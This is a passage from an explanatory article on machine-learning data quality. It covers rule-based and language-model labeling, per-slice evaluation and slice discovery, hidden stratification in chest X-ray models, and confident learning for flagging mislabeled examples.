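It takes more hand-checked labels to match careful rules than careless ones. Zhang and colleagues revised the existing ChemProt rules after studying 250 examples and consulting a doctoral student in neuroscience. They put spaces around some keywords because a search for "not" also matched "notable". They dropped a rule for "induce" because it was too general, and added a check to seven rules for how far apart the chemical and the protein were in the sentence.

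The revised rules covered slightly less of the test set (81%, down from 86%), but the share of their labels that were correct rose from 55% to 63%. Measured by F1, the crossover moved from about 800 hand-checked labels to about 1,600. The improvement in accuracy was smaller. The lead in the table is already down to half a point at 803 labels, so the doubled crossover exaggerates the practical benefit, which is mostly for teams with a few hundred hand-checked labels or fewer.

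Rules are also easy to reuse. MASSIVE contains the same requests in many languages, and Zhang and colleagues had rules only for English. To train a Chinese model, they translated the unlabeled Chinese requests into English, ran the English rules on the translations, and attached the labels to the original Chinese text. The deployed model then handles Chinese requests without translation.

This gave crossovers above 1,000 labels in Chinese and Japanese without any new rules. The models were about as accurate as models trained on the rules' labels for the original English requests. For Norwegian, the researchers kept only 20% of the unlabeled requests and replaced the rest with English requests translated into Norwegian, and the crossover was above 1,500. Translating users' requests into English and giving them to an English model worked less well. Real Norwegian users may ask different things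 from English users, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

The researchers also reused rules for 18 broad intents on a version of the task with 60 narrower ones, picking a narrower intent at random within the broad one the rules had chosen. Many of the resulting labels must have been wrong, but the crossover was still above 500.

### Where the two studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues reproduced the earlier study's results on the older datasets. Both groups found that weak labels help most when hand-checked labels are very scarce, and neither found that elaborate methods reliably beat simple ones.

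Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups count labels. Zhu and colleagues count them per class, and ten per class means 20 labels for film reviews but 770 for BANKING77. The 1,000 hand-checked banking questions are only 13 per class, and with that many the rules' lead is down to 1.6 points. The two groups' conclusions are close on that dataset.

The two findings also compare different things. The finding about ten labels per class compares hand-checked labels with weak ones, while the crossover compares hand-checked labels alone with a combination of both. On ChemProt with 50 examples per class, hand-checked labels score 70.7%, the rules score 58.3%, and the two together score 73.7%. The rules are still useful there, even though they do far worse than hand-checked labels on their own.

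The disagreement is about which tasks are typical. A company that needs to distinguish dozens of intents or find rare events has a task more like BANKING77 or Claude9 than like classifying film reviews. It is less clear whether rules are the better choice for tasks that need expertise. Expert labels are expensive, but so are rules that an expert has to help write, and Zhu and colleagues point out that few people can both judge the examples and program. Neither study measured how long the rules took to write, so we can't tell from them which approach is cheaper.

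### When a language model can label directly

A language model can label text from a description of the classes, with no rules and no training labels. In an early test by Zhang and colleagues, using 250 test examples from each of their datasets, GPT-4o did poorly on ChemProt and Claude9 but well on Amazon31, possibly because its training data included the reviews. It also wrote worse rules than people did. Its rules for Amazon31 covered 99% of reviews but were right only 26% of the time, while the human rules covered 63% and were right 70% of the time.

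*Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with rules that a program had repaired. The program tests the rules on up to 150 hand-checked examples and adds conditions to those that give wrong labels. A rule that labels every product review containing "star" as positive, for example, might get an exception for reviews that also contain "one". GPT-4o was the most accurate labeler on six of seven datasets. The repaired rules were more accurate on ChemProt, at 37.9% against GPT-4o's 27.4%, but both figures are low. In BoxWRENCH, a model trained on just 100 hand-checked ChemProt labels reached 50.4%.

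Newer models have not removed the need for hand-checked labels. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the model in each of 24 recent papers with Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option. Jev received the papers' label definitions but no labeled examples. It matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets.

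It did this on all 8 test sets where the published method had not learned from the paper's labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had. Models from three other companies had similar results. The overall success rate of 12 in 46 probably understates success on everyday tasks, because the researchers deliberately chose many papers they expected to be hard.

Jev fell short on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of these shortfalls mainly to an annotation convention that the label's name doesn't reveal. In one dataset of hateful posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups, whether or not they call for violence. The label was correct for 150 posts, and Jev gave it to 85. The invented prompt in earlier sections that didn't mention elevation has the same flaw.

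This explanation is plausible, but the direct test supports it only modestly. Adding sentences that stated the conventions raised Jev's scores by 2.5 points, while a full search for better questions, using labeled examples, raised them by 14.4 points. Either the conventions explain only part of the problem, or a few sentences are a poor substitute for examples.

The researchers also tested what 500 hand-checked training labels would add. They report how much of the gap between Jev with a prompt alone and the published method was closed. On a task about the stance of social-media posts, for example, Jev scored 60.7 with a prompt alone and 77.0 with improved questions, while the published method scored 81.2. The improved questions therefore closed about 80% of the gap (16.3 of 20.5 points).

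| Method | Hand-checked labels | Median share of gap closed | Cost of building it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev with a prompt | none | 0% | none |
| Jev with adjusted probabilities | 400 | 23% | $0.04 |
| Jev with improved questions | 500 plus validation | 72% | $1.66 |
| Small model trained on the labels | 500 plus validation | 59% | 0.37 GPU-hours |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained on the labels | 500 plus validation | 97% | 1.03 GPU-hours |

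To improve the questions, a language model proposes new versions over several rounds, and a small classifier learns how Jev's answers relate to the correct labels. Šuppa and Kopčan developed this search partly on the same test data they report results on, which could inflate those results. On five test sets they added afterward, the search still closed a median of 72% of the gap. It used between 876 and 1,500 hand-checked labels, including validation data, though the published methods often had many more.

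### Training on a language model's labels

A team can use the language model's labels to train a smaller model instead of deploying the language model itself. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training on expert labels to find tweets about specific security threats. Two experts labeled 1,497 training tweets and 400 test tweets. Llama-3.3-70B labeled another 11,451 for well under a dollar.

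Four small models trained on the expert labels had F1 scores between 93.5 and 95.4. When trained on the language model's labels, they scored 1.1 to 2.3 points lower, despite having more than seven times as many examples. Three of them lost about three points when the number of machine labels was limited to the number of expert labels. For many products, a loss of two points of F1 would be acceptable if it avoided the labeling work. But the researchers had discarded 103 tweets on which the experts disagreed, so the scores would probably be lower on ordinary tweets.

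Training on all the labels together gave a lower score than training on the expert labels alone for three of the four models, probably because the 11,451 machine labels outweighed the 1,497 better ones. Zhu and colleagues had also tried mixing weak and hand-checked labels, which usually did worse than training on the weak ones first and the hand-checked ones last. Kurniawan and colleagues might have gained more from their machine labels by training in that order.

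*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which deals with accounting rules, found no clear difference between training on 1,616 human-labeled pairs and training on 4,930 pairs on which three language models agreed. Human labels did better on regulations that appeared in training, and machine labels did better on new ones. The test included only 25 new regulations, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds of labels are equally good.

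### Rules first, then a language model

A labelling method can also combine rules with a language model. *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to extract 14 facts from each of 2,923 hospital reports on CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. Doctors had filled in a standard template but could edit the text afterward. In the combined method, rules handle every field that matches the template exactly, and a language model handles only the rest. A report counts as correct only if all 14 fields are right.

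| Method | Correct reports | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 95.0% | 32.8 hours | €1,229.50 |
| Rules | 91.3% | under 1 second | not measured |
| Language models (average of 22) | 85.1% | 12.4 hours | €2.60 |
| Rules, then language model | 98.5% | 1.8 hours | €0.40 |

The average for language models is misleadingly low because it includes some very small ones. The smallest Qwen3 model got 54.3% of reports right, while GPT-4.1-mini got 96.1%. GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate than the radiologists and cost 0.18 cents per report, compared with 42 cents for the radiologists.

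The test also favors the combined method. The researchers used the rules' output as the correct answer wherever the rules had accepted a field, and two radiologists reviewed only the rejected fields. If the rules accepted a wrong value, the combined method got credit for repeating it. *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, checked 400 accepted fields and found no errors by the rules.

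That is reassuring, but by their calculation the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75% per field. With 14 fields per report and independent errors, up to about 10% of reports could then contain a hidden mistake, which is more than the gap between the combined method and the radiologists. The division of labor still makes sense for text that mostly follows a template, since only 14% of the reports had a field that needed the language model.

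### What the labels cost

The costs in the CT study leave out the work of writing and maintaining the rules, which can be the largest expense. *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* estimates that rules for classifying the behavior of a disease from clinical notes took about two months of full-time work. A GPT-4 prompt with similar results took about a day to write. Rules for extracting a patient's age at diagnosis took another two weeks and found 78% of the cases in the individual notes, while GPT-4 found all of them. The rules were more precise when the researchers combined each patient's notes.

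Language-model labels are usually cheap, but the price depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that labels from three crowd workers cost £0.41 per example. It estimates that labels from a language model cost at most a quarter of a cent on the researchers' own hardware, but about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, much closer to the crowd workers' price. Li and colleagues spent $254.42 on GPT-4o, which they call prohibitive, but the radiologists' time in the CT study cost more than four times as much.

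Labeling with a language model becomes prohibitively expensive for very large collections. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labeling all of FineWeb-Edu, a huge set of educational web pages, with Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. The researchers instead had a language model label a subset and trained cheaper classifiers on those labels.

A team needs hand-checked labels to check whether a cheap source of labels is good enough, and on some tasks experts don't agree on what is correct. In *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026), replacing any one of four human annotators with a language model significantly lowered the group's agreement. But the two experts agreed with each other less than one of them did with a non-expert, so agreement is a doubtful measure of accuracy on that task.

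In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three experts reviewed 101 texts on which GPT-4 and the original human labels disagreed, without knowing which label was which. Each expert chose each source's label almost equally often. The experts also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.44 for one pair and below 0.2 for the other two, where 0 is chance level. They would have had to agree on what the labels meant before checking more examples could show which source was better.

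## Finding faults by measuring each subset of the data

A model can fail completely on an important kind of question while its overall score barely changes. Ré and colleagues give the example of a product feature that accounts for only 0.1% of questions but appears in an advertisement. Getting all of those questions wrong lowers the model's overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Training also tends to improve the model little on these questions, because it minimizes the average loss, which 0.1% of the examples barely affect.

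Improvements on a small subset can also be hard to see in the overall score. Wang, Lee and colleagues at Amazon raised an intent classifier's accuracy on short requests by 7 points (*Learning Slice-Aware Representations with Mixture of Attentions*, 2021). Only 122 of the 5,124 test requests were short, so this added less than 0.2 points to the overall score.

Engineers therefore also measure quality on slices, which are named subsets of the data such as "short requests" or "questions about nutrition". Products commonly have hundreds of slices, according to Ré and colleagues.

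### One round of diagnosis

In the example from earlier sections, a faulty prompt led a language model to label all 5,000 elevation questions in the training set HEIGHT. All numbers in this example are invented.

The engineers start by reading the assistant's logs, which contain kinds of questions that nobody thought to include in the test set. They notice that people who ask for Denver's elevation often rephrase the question and ask again. They define a slice called "elevation questions" and write a short program that finds these questions by searching for "elevation", "altitude" and "above sea level".

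To measure the model's accuracy on this slice, they take 200 matching questions from the logs and have annotators label them by hand, because labels from the faulty prompt would hide the problem. The model gets 6 of them right, an accuracy of 3%, compared with 95% overall.

They then look at the slice's training labels, separated by source, and check up to 100 from each.

| Source | Labels in the slice | Correct among 100 checked |
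|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 150 | 0 |
| Database rule | 4,000 | 60 |
| Language model | 5,000 | 0 |
| Combined label | 5,000 | 0 |

The database rule is right about cities but labels every question about a mountain as HEIGHT. Its correct votes make no difference because the label model gives the language model more weight, based on the language model's accuracy on other questions.

The engineers add a sentence about elevation to the prompt, rerun it on the 5,000 questions, and make both rules abstain when a question mentions elevation. They then retrain the model, and it gets 93% of a fresh sample of elevation questions right. If no source could have labeled the elevation questions, the engineers would have paid annotators or written new examples.

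Before releasing the new model, the engineers compare it with the old one on every other slice. Accuracy on questions about mountain heights has fallen from 96% to 88%, because the language model now labels "how high is mont blanc" as an elevation question. The engineers have to decide which intent that question belongs to, change the prompt again and repeat the round.

Retesting hundreds of slices after every change can be expensive, particularly if the product calls a language model. *CASPER* (2026) is about choosing which slices to retest first. Developers of language models also measure slices to trace faults back to training, as OpenAI did when it investigated its models' frequent mentions of goblins (covered in a later section).

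### Apple's Overton

Apple built Overton, the system introduced in the first section, around this routine. By 2019 the company had used Overton for over a year, and products based on it had answered billions of questions.

Engineers who use Overton don't write model code. They choose a schema, a file that lists the inputs and the tasks, such as finding the intent. Overton then selects a model design, trains the model and prepares it for deployment. Many products' schemas had not changed in more than a year.

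Engineers using Overton spend their time on a data file. Each line holds one question with its labels for every task, and each label is tagged with its source. Engineers can therefore look up every label that a certain rule produced, or every question on which two sources disagree. Overton estimates each source's accuracy with methods from the Snorkel project and uses the resulting probabilities in training.

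Engineers can also attach their own tags to questions, such as the date when a batch of labels arrived or the method that produced it. Overton reports accuracy, precision and recall, or a confusion matrix for each tag. Ré and colleagues say an engineer's main job is to work out what kind of labels would improve results on a slice (a subset of the data), then correct its labels or add new ones. Annotators and engineers maintain the test sets by hand, and people check the validation data too.

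The paper compares four products with the systems that Overton replaced.

| Staff and budget | Fewer errors than the previous system | Errors reduced by a factor of | Weak supervision as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 2.9 | 80% |
| Medium | 82% | 5.6 | 96% |
| Medium | 72% | 3.6 | 98% |
| Low | 40% | 1.7 | 99% |

The abstract gives a range of 1.7 to 2.9, which leaves out the two medium-sized products with the largest improvements. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

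These are big gains, but Ré and colleagues were reporting on their own company's systems and published only relative numbers. An 82% reduction could mean a drop in the error rate from 50% to 9%, or from 1% to 0.18%. Overton also changed the models, their tuning, the labels and the monitoring all at once, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from finding and fixing bad labels.

A separate test gives some evidence that the number of weak labels mattered. Increasing the training data from about 30,000 examples to 1 million raised quality by more than 12% on two tasks and by 5% on a third.

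### Slice-based learning

Sometimes a slice's labels are correct but the model still does badly on it, because the pattern in the slice differs from the pattern in the rest of the data. Overton can then give the slice some extra capacity in the model. The method comes from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Slice-based Learning*, and works as follows:

1. Engineers write slicing functions, which are short programs that mark the examples in a slice. For a self-driving car, one function might mark night-time images by their brightness, and another might mark images in which an existing detector finds a bicycle.
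2. The main network turns each example into a list of numbers, called a representation. For each slice, a small added layer learns to predict from this representation whether the slicing function would mark the example.
3. Another added layer for each slice, the slice expert, produces its own version of the representation. It learns only from the examples in its slice. One further expert, the base expert, learns from all examples.
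4. An attention mechanism gives each expert a weight. The model averages the experts' representations using these weights and makes its final prediction from the result.

Because of the second step, the slicing functions don't have to run after deployment, so they can be slow or use private data, as the labeling functions at Google can.

For yes-or-no tasks, an expert's weight depends on q, the score for belonging to its slice, and p, the expert's prediction score. The sign of p gives the expert's answer and its size gives the expert's confidence:

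weight of expert i = e^(qᵢ + |pᵢ|) / sum over all experts j of e^(qⱼ + |pⱼ|)

Suppose a question about Denver's elevation gets the invented scores below.

| Expert | q | Size of p | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 1 | 27% |
| Elevation | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Nutrition | −3 | 0.5 | under 0.1% |

The elevation expert has the most influence on the answer, and the nutrition expert has almost none.

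Chen and colleagues first tested slice-based learning on artificial data. A straight line separated more than 95% of the points into two classes, but two small slices near the line followed different patterns. They compared the method with a plain network and with a mixture of experts, which trains a whole network for each slice. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Method | Overall | Slice 1 | Slice 2 |
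|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.6 | 52.9 | 68.8 |
| Mixture of experts | 98.5 | 88.2 | 87.5 |
| Slice-based learning | 97.9 | 91.2 | 81.3 |

Slice-based learning scored an average of 25 points higher than the plain network on the two slices. The paper's text gives the average as 38.2, but that is the gain on the first slice alone. Slice-based learning's scores were close to those of the mixture of experts, and it used about half as many parameters. All the slice scores are multiples of 1/34 or 1/16, so the slices probably had only 34 and 16 test examples. If so, the scores of slice-based learning and the mixture of experts differed by one test example on each slice.

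The next table shows the gains over a plain model on three real tasks: judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA), judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and spotting cyclists in video.

| Task | Overall gain | Average gain on slices | Largest gain on a slice | Mixture of experts' largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.5 | 2.5 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| RTE | 2.5 | 4.6 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
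| Cyclists | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.6 | ran out of memory |

The abstract reports gains of up to 19.0 F1 points on slices and 4.6 overall. But the 19.0 comes from CoLA, which the researchers scored by Matthews correlation, a different measure of agreement between predictions and labels. The 4.6 matches the average gain on RTE's slices, while the largest overall gain on these three tasks is 2.5. A team can probably judge what to expect better from the average slice gains of 2.3 to 4.6 points than from the largest gain, which is the best of several slices.

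Wang and colleagues found smaller benefits when they tried the original method on requests spanning 64 intents. Accuracy rose by about 2 points on each of three slices, but F1 rose by 1 point on one slice and didn't change on the other two. Their own version produced the 7-point gain on short requests but lost 1 point on requests containing the word "time".

Much larger gains may be possible on some subsets. Ré and colleagues mention an improvement of over 50 F1 points on rare questions with complicated ambiguities, with the same training data. They don't give the size of that subset or its original score.

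Slice-based learning won't fix wrong labels, because each expert learns from its slice's own labels. With the faulty prompt, an expert on elevation would learn even more reliably to answer HEIGHT. Engineers should therefore check a slice's labels before adding model capacity for that slice.

### Small slices and false alarms

A slice that makes up 0.1% of traffic has about 10 examples in a random test set of 10,000. Suppose the model gets 7 of them right. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a percentage, is

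(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of examples, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so the slice could be nearly fine or badly broken.

Engineers can narrow the interval by searching the logs for more examples of the slice. With 300 hand-checked examples and the same 70% accuracy, the interval is about 65% to 75%. A random sample would need about 300,000 questions to include that many. However, the searched sample will not include phrasings that the search program misses.

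Measuring many slices also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, testing 200 slices that have no fault will produce 10 false alarms on average. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on every slice. The chance that it gets three or more of 10 questions wrong is 1.2%, so such a result looks like strong evidence of a fault when an engineer considers only one slice. Among 200 slices of that size, two or three will have such a result by chance, on average.

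The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 slices, the threshold for each is 0.025%. In this example, an alarm would then require five wrong answers out of 10, so the correction also misses many real faults. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices, so a team can accept, say, one false alarm for every nine real faults.

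Engineers can also look for suspicious slices in one part of the data and test them again on another part. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, used both safeguards on the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5, splitting the questions from one benchmark into two parts. In the first part, the error rate was 36 points lower on questions dense with named entities than on the others, but in the second part the gap was 5 points. The first gap was probably so large because the researchers had picked it from 34 candidates.

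Their method randomly shuffles which examples belong to each slice, then compares the real slice with the shuffled copies. It confirmed several patterns on a test they had designed to contain a strong one, where the error rate was 65% on questions requiring three table lookups and 7.5% on those requiring one. It confirmed none on two public benchmarks, though SliceLine, an automatic search tool, had found groups there with error rates of up to 93%.

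The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gave the same results in all three cases. It also raised fewer false alarms than the researchers' own method when they shuffled the errors to remove any real pattern, so teams have little reason to avoid the standard procedure.

Failing to find a faulty slice is weak evidence that a model has none. In simulations with test sets of 115 to 160 questions, Repantis and colleagues' method detected fewer than 10% of real gaps of 5 to 15 points. It was reliable only for gaps of at least 36 points.

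### X-rays without chest drains

The methods above require somebody to suspect a slice and name it. The best-known example of a slice nobody had named comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which examined a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays.

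The model had an AUC of 0.87, meaning it ranked a random X-ray with a pneumothorax above a random X-ray without one 87% of the time. A radiologist reviewed the cases the model had missed and noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labeled the drains in the test set and measured the model's performance separately on cases with and without them.

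The model's AUC for detecting pneumothorax was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. A drain, which treats the condition, is easy to see and usually appears with a pneumothorax, so the model had probably learned to look for the drain. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. The model did worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

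A later study suggests that more detailed labels can prevent this failure. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial model trained to recognize 124 findings, including drains. The model's AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 and was not meaningfully lower on cases without drains. Performance fell most for patients who weren't upright, the only group in the study that the training labels didn't cover.

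This result is encouraging but not conclusive. The lead author worked for the company that sells the model, and only 65 of the ordinary cases had no drain. A pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down, which could explain the drop even if no label were missing.

### Automatic slice discovery

Since a radiologist can't review every error, researchers have built programs that search for faulty slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a chosen margin. The group should also be coherent, so that a person can tell what its members have in common. The search uses validation data because large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves few mistakes to study.

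One approach searches over attributes the data already has, such as language, length or date. A program measures the error rate for each attribute and combination of attributes, and reports the worst. With 40 yes-or-no attributes there are 79,040 combinations of three, so false alarms are a serious concern. *CASPER* describes a tool that considers only combinations that occur often enough and removes near-duplicates.

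A second approach needs no attributes. Domino, a widely used method from 2022, uses an outside model to represent each image as numbers, then groups images with similar content and similar errors. It describes each group with the phrase whose representation is closest to the group's. *k*-means, a simpler clustering method, groups similar examples without considering errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used it on the chest X-rays to find one cluster with many errors, where 17% of cases had drains, and one with few errors, where 84% did. In a second dataset of bone and joint X-rays, *k*-means failed to separate the known subgroups.

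More recent methods use language models to propose attributes or explain what went wrong. *ProbeAgent* (2026) does this for AI agents by building new tasks that a program can check, grouping an agent's failures by cause and describing each group.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on four image datasets with known faults. In one, a model tends to misclassify land birds photographed over water. For each known faulty group, the researchers took the discovered slice that matched it best and counted how many of the slice's ten most typical examples belonged to the group. The table shows the average percentages for ordinary neural networks.

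| Method | Birds | Faces | Cats and dogs | Sums of digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 53 | 61 | 75 | 44 |
| GEORGE | 34 | 55 | 64 | 33 |
| HiBug2 | 25 | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| Spotlight | 5 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| *k*-means | 5 | 20 | 12 | 5 |

Even these modest scores are optimistic, because they rely on picking the best-matching slice, which an engineer who doesn't know the fault can't do. Domino's slices were also much less pure than their top ten examples suggest. Only 5% of all the bird images in the matching slices belonged to the known groups.

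Konforti and colleagues' own method scored between 78% and 100%. It works only on models that first predict human-readable concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then use them to choose a class. In the bird dataset the concepts included the background, and in the digit dataset they included the color that caused one of the faults. The method was therefore given a name for the cause, which engineers often don't have.

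Descriptions can be misleading even when the slice is real. One tool described a group of misclassified photos of women as "native", and Domino described it as "man". *GH-ESD* (2025) also points out that the usual score is based on which examples are in a slice and doesn't measure whether the description is useful.

People can also misread slices. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 40 slices to 15 participants, who described where they thought an object detector was failing. The researchers then tested the detector on new images that matched each description. Slices from Domino and a similar tool led to correct descriptions more often than random collections of errors did, but many descriptions were still wrong.

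Participants often described the same slice differently. A description that fitted more of the images in a slice was no more likely to be correct. Even if most images in a slice contain snow, for example, the detector may work well on other snowy images. Engineers should therefore treat a discovered slice as a hypothesis and test it on new examples.

A person can also guide the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a program groups errors from a toxicity classifier, and an annotator judges whether selected examples belong to the same slice. On several slices, the method achieved competitive accuracy using 2–10% of the available judgments.

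### Discovered groups in real hospital data

The known faults in the benchmarks are mostly simple and strong, so tests on real data are more informative. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognize enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They used a version of Domino to divide the test images into 15 groups. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, but only from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex and race.

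The comparison overstates what the method discovered. The clustering used the model's own predictions, and nearly all the images in the group with 61% accuracy are ones the model classified as showing an enlarged heart. That accuracy is therefore close to the model's precision, which the researchers could have measured without clustering.

Other groups were more useful. The model was 76% accurate on one that contained many patients with pacemakers. The researchers retrained the model to reduce errors on its worst group, using membership in the discovered group rather than pacemaker labels. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy patients, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so a gain this small could be due to chance.

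Some groups had no clear explanation, even though the dataset records an unusually large amount of information. The groups also changed when the researchers represented the images with a model trained on medical data instead of a general one. Four of the 15 new groups were associated with lung diseases, while none of the original groups were. A team that runs one discovery method once will therefore probably miss some faults.

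### Telling a labeling fault from other causes

A low score on a slice doesn't show why the model fails. The labels may be wrong, the slice may have too few examples, or the correct answer may be hard to determine from the input. The model may also rely on a misleading cue, such as a chest drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found likely examples of each. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal", only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease were labeled "abnormal". The model's AUC was 0.76 for those cases and 0.91 overall. Examples were plentiful, since 43% of the abnormal images showed the disease. But its signs are subtle, so the labels may not be the only cause of the lower AUC.

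Models don't always do worse on rare subsets. Metal hardware, such as screws, appeared in 11% of the abnormal images, yet the model's AUC for those images was 0.98, because metal is easy to see. Another model found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 6% of the cases. It found 95.7% of another, similarly rare type of fracture, so subtlety probably mattered more than the number of examples.

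The quickest check is to have a competent person relabel about 50 training examples from the slice without seeing the existing labels. If 40 of the existing labels are wrong in the same way, the source is at fault. If none are wrong, the true error rate in the slice is probably below 6%, and the engineers should look for another cause. They should also check the slice's test labels, because wrong ones may make the model's correct predictions count as errors. Programs that look for individual wrong labels, which the next section covers, can help choose which labels to check.

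If the labels are correct, engineers can train on a quarter, half and all of the slice's examples and compare the results. Accuracy that rises from 70% to 78% to 84% suggests that more examples would help. If accuracy stays at 70%, the slice may be hard or the model may depend on a misleading cue. Having two experts label the same examples helps to show which. If the experts often disagree, the input may not contain enough information or the categories may be unclear.

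| Cause | Existing labels | Effect of more examples like the current ones | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty source | Often wrong in the same way | None, if they come from the same source | Correcting the source and relabeling |
| Too few examples | Mostly correct | Accuracy keeps rising | Collecting and labeling more |
| Hard to decide | Experts disagree or need more information | Accuracy levels off | Better inputs, clearer categories or human review |
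| Misleading cue | Mostly correct | Little, if the cue is still as common | Examples where the cue and the answer don't match |

Konforti and colleagues' concept-based models can separate some of these causes more directly. In one slice of the digit dataset, the model misclassified one kind of "3" as a "2" and so got the sum wrong, which suggests that it needed more examples of that shape. In another slice, it recognized both digits correctly but gave the wrong sum, because that pair rarely appeared without the color red in training.

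An engineer can also blame errors on the wrong property, because properties often occur together. For example, errors on elevation questions might look like errors on questions about Colorado. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, accounted for such overlaps. A distorted tissue pattern still raised the risk that the model would miss an abnormality, but race and breast density had no significant association with missed cases. Engineers could run the same check by comparing elevation questions with other questions about Colorado.

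The remedy for a group's high error rate depends on its cause. For the X-ray groups, Bissoto and colleagues suggest adjusting the model's probabilities when a group differs in a medically relevant way, such as age. They suggest taking another image when the angle distorts the heart's apparent size, and retraining when the model relies on something irrelevant, such as a pacemaker. If nobody can explain the errors, the hospital can still send that group's cases to a specialist while engineers keep looking for the cause.

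## Finding individual wrong labels in training and test sets

Relabeling 50 examples can show that a slice has a faulty source, but it won't find wrong labels scattered through the rest of the data. Checking all 100,000 labels by hand would defeat the purpose of using cheap sources. Researchers have written programs that rank labels by how suspicious they look, so people only need to check the top of the list. Most of these programs compare each label with a model's prediction, so they can miss mistakes that the model has also learned.

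### Confident learning

One of the most widely used methods is confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021. It works in four steps:

1. Predict each example's label with a model that has not trained on that example. Engineers can split the data into four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until every example has a prediction. A model that had trained on an example might only repeat a label it had memorized.
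2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold is the average probability that the model gives to the class on examples labeled with that class.
3. Count the examples in a table of given labels against likely labels. An example's likely label is the class whose probability reaches its threshold. If several classes do, the most probable one counts, and if none does, the example stays out of the table.
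4. Scale the table up to the full number of given labels to estimate how many are wrong in each direction. Flag about that many examples, and start the review list with those whose given label has the lowest probability.

The table below applies this to ten questions with invented probabilities. An asterisk marks a wrong label.

| Question | Given label | Model's probability of HEIGHT |
|---|---|---|
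| how tall is mount everest | HEIGHT | 95% |
| what is the president's height | HEIGHT | 90% |
| how high is the eiffel tower | HEIGHT | 75% |
| is lebron james over two meters | HEIGHT | 45% |
| play wuthering heights | HEIGHT* | 10% |
| will it rain in paris tomorrow | OTHER | 2% |
| set a timer for ten minutes | OTHER | 3% |
| how old is the eiffel tower | OTHER | 20% |
| do you know how tall tales begin | OTHER | 60% |
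| how tall is the president of the united states | OTHER* | 85% |

The five questions labeled HEIGHT have an average HEIGHT probability of 63%, so that is the threshold for HEIGHT. The five labeled OTHER have an average OTHER probability of 66%. The questions about LeBron James and tall tales reach neither threshold, which leaves eight to count.

| | Likely HEIGHT | Likely OTHER |
|---|---|---|
| Given HEIGHT | 3 | 1 |
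| Given OTHER | 1 | 3 |

Two of the eight, or 25%, have a likely label that differs from the given one. Scaling this to ten questions gives an estimate of 2.5 wrong labels, while the actual number is two. The review list starts with "play wuthering heights", whose given label has a probability of 10%, followed by the question about the president, at 15%. A simpler rule that flags every label to which the model assigns a lower probability than the alternative would also flag the questions about LeBron James and the tall tales, whose labels are correct.

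Separate thresholds for each class help when a model's confidence is lower for some classes than others. Suppose the model gives a rare class an average probability of 40% on examples with that label, and gives OTHER an average of 90% on examples labeled OTHER. An example labeled OTHER that gets 45% for the rare class and 55% for OTHER then counts as probably mislabeled, because 45% is above the rare class's average and 55% is well below OTHER's.

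### Loss and neighbors

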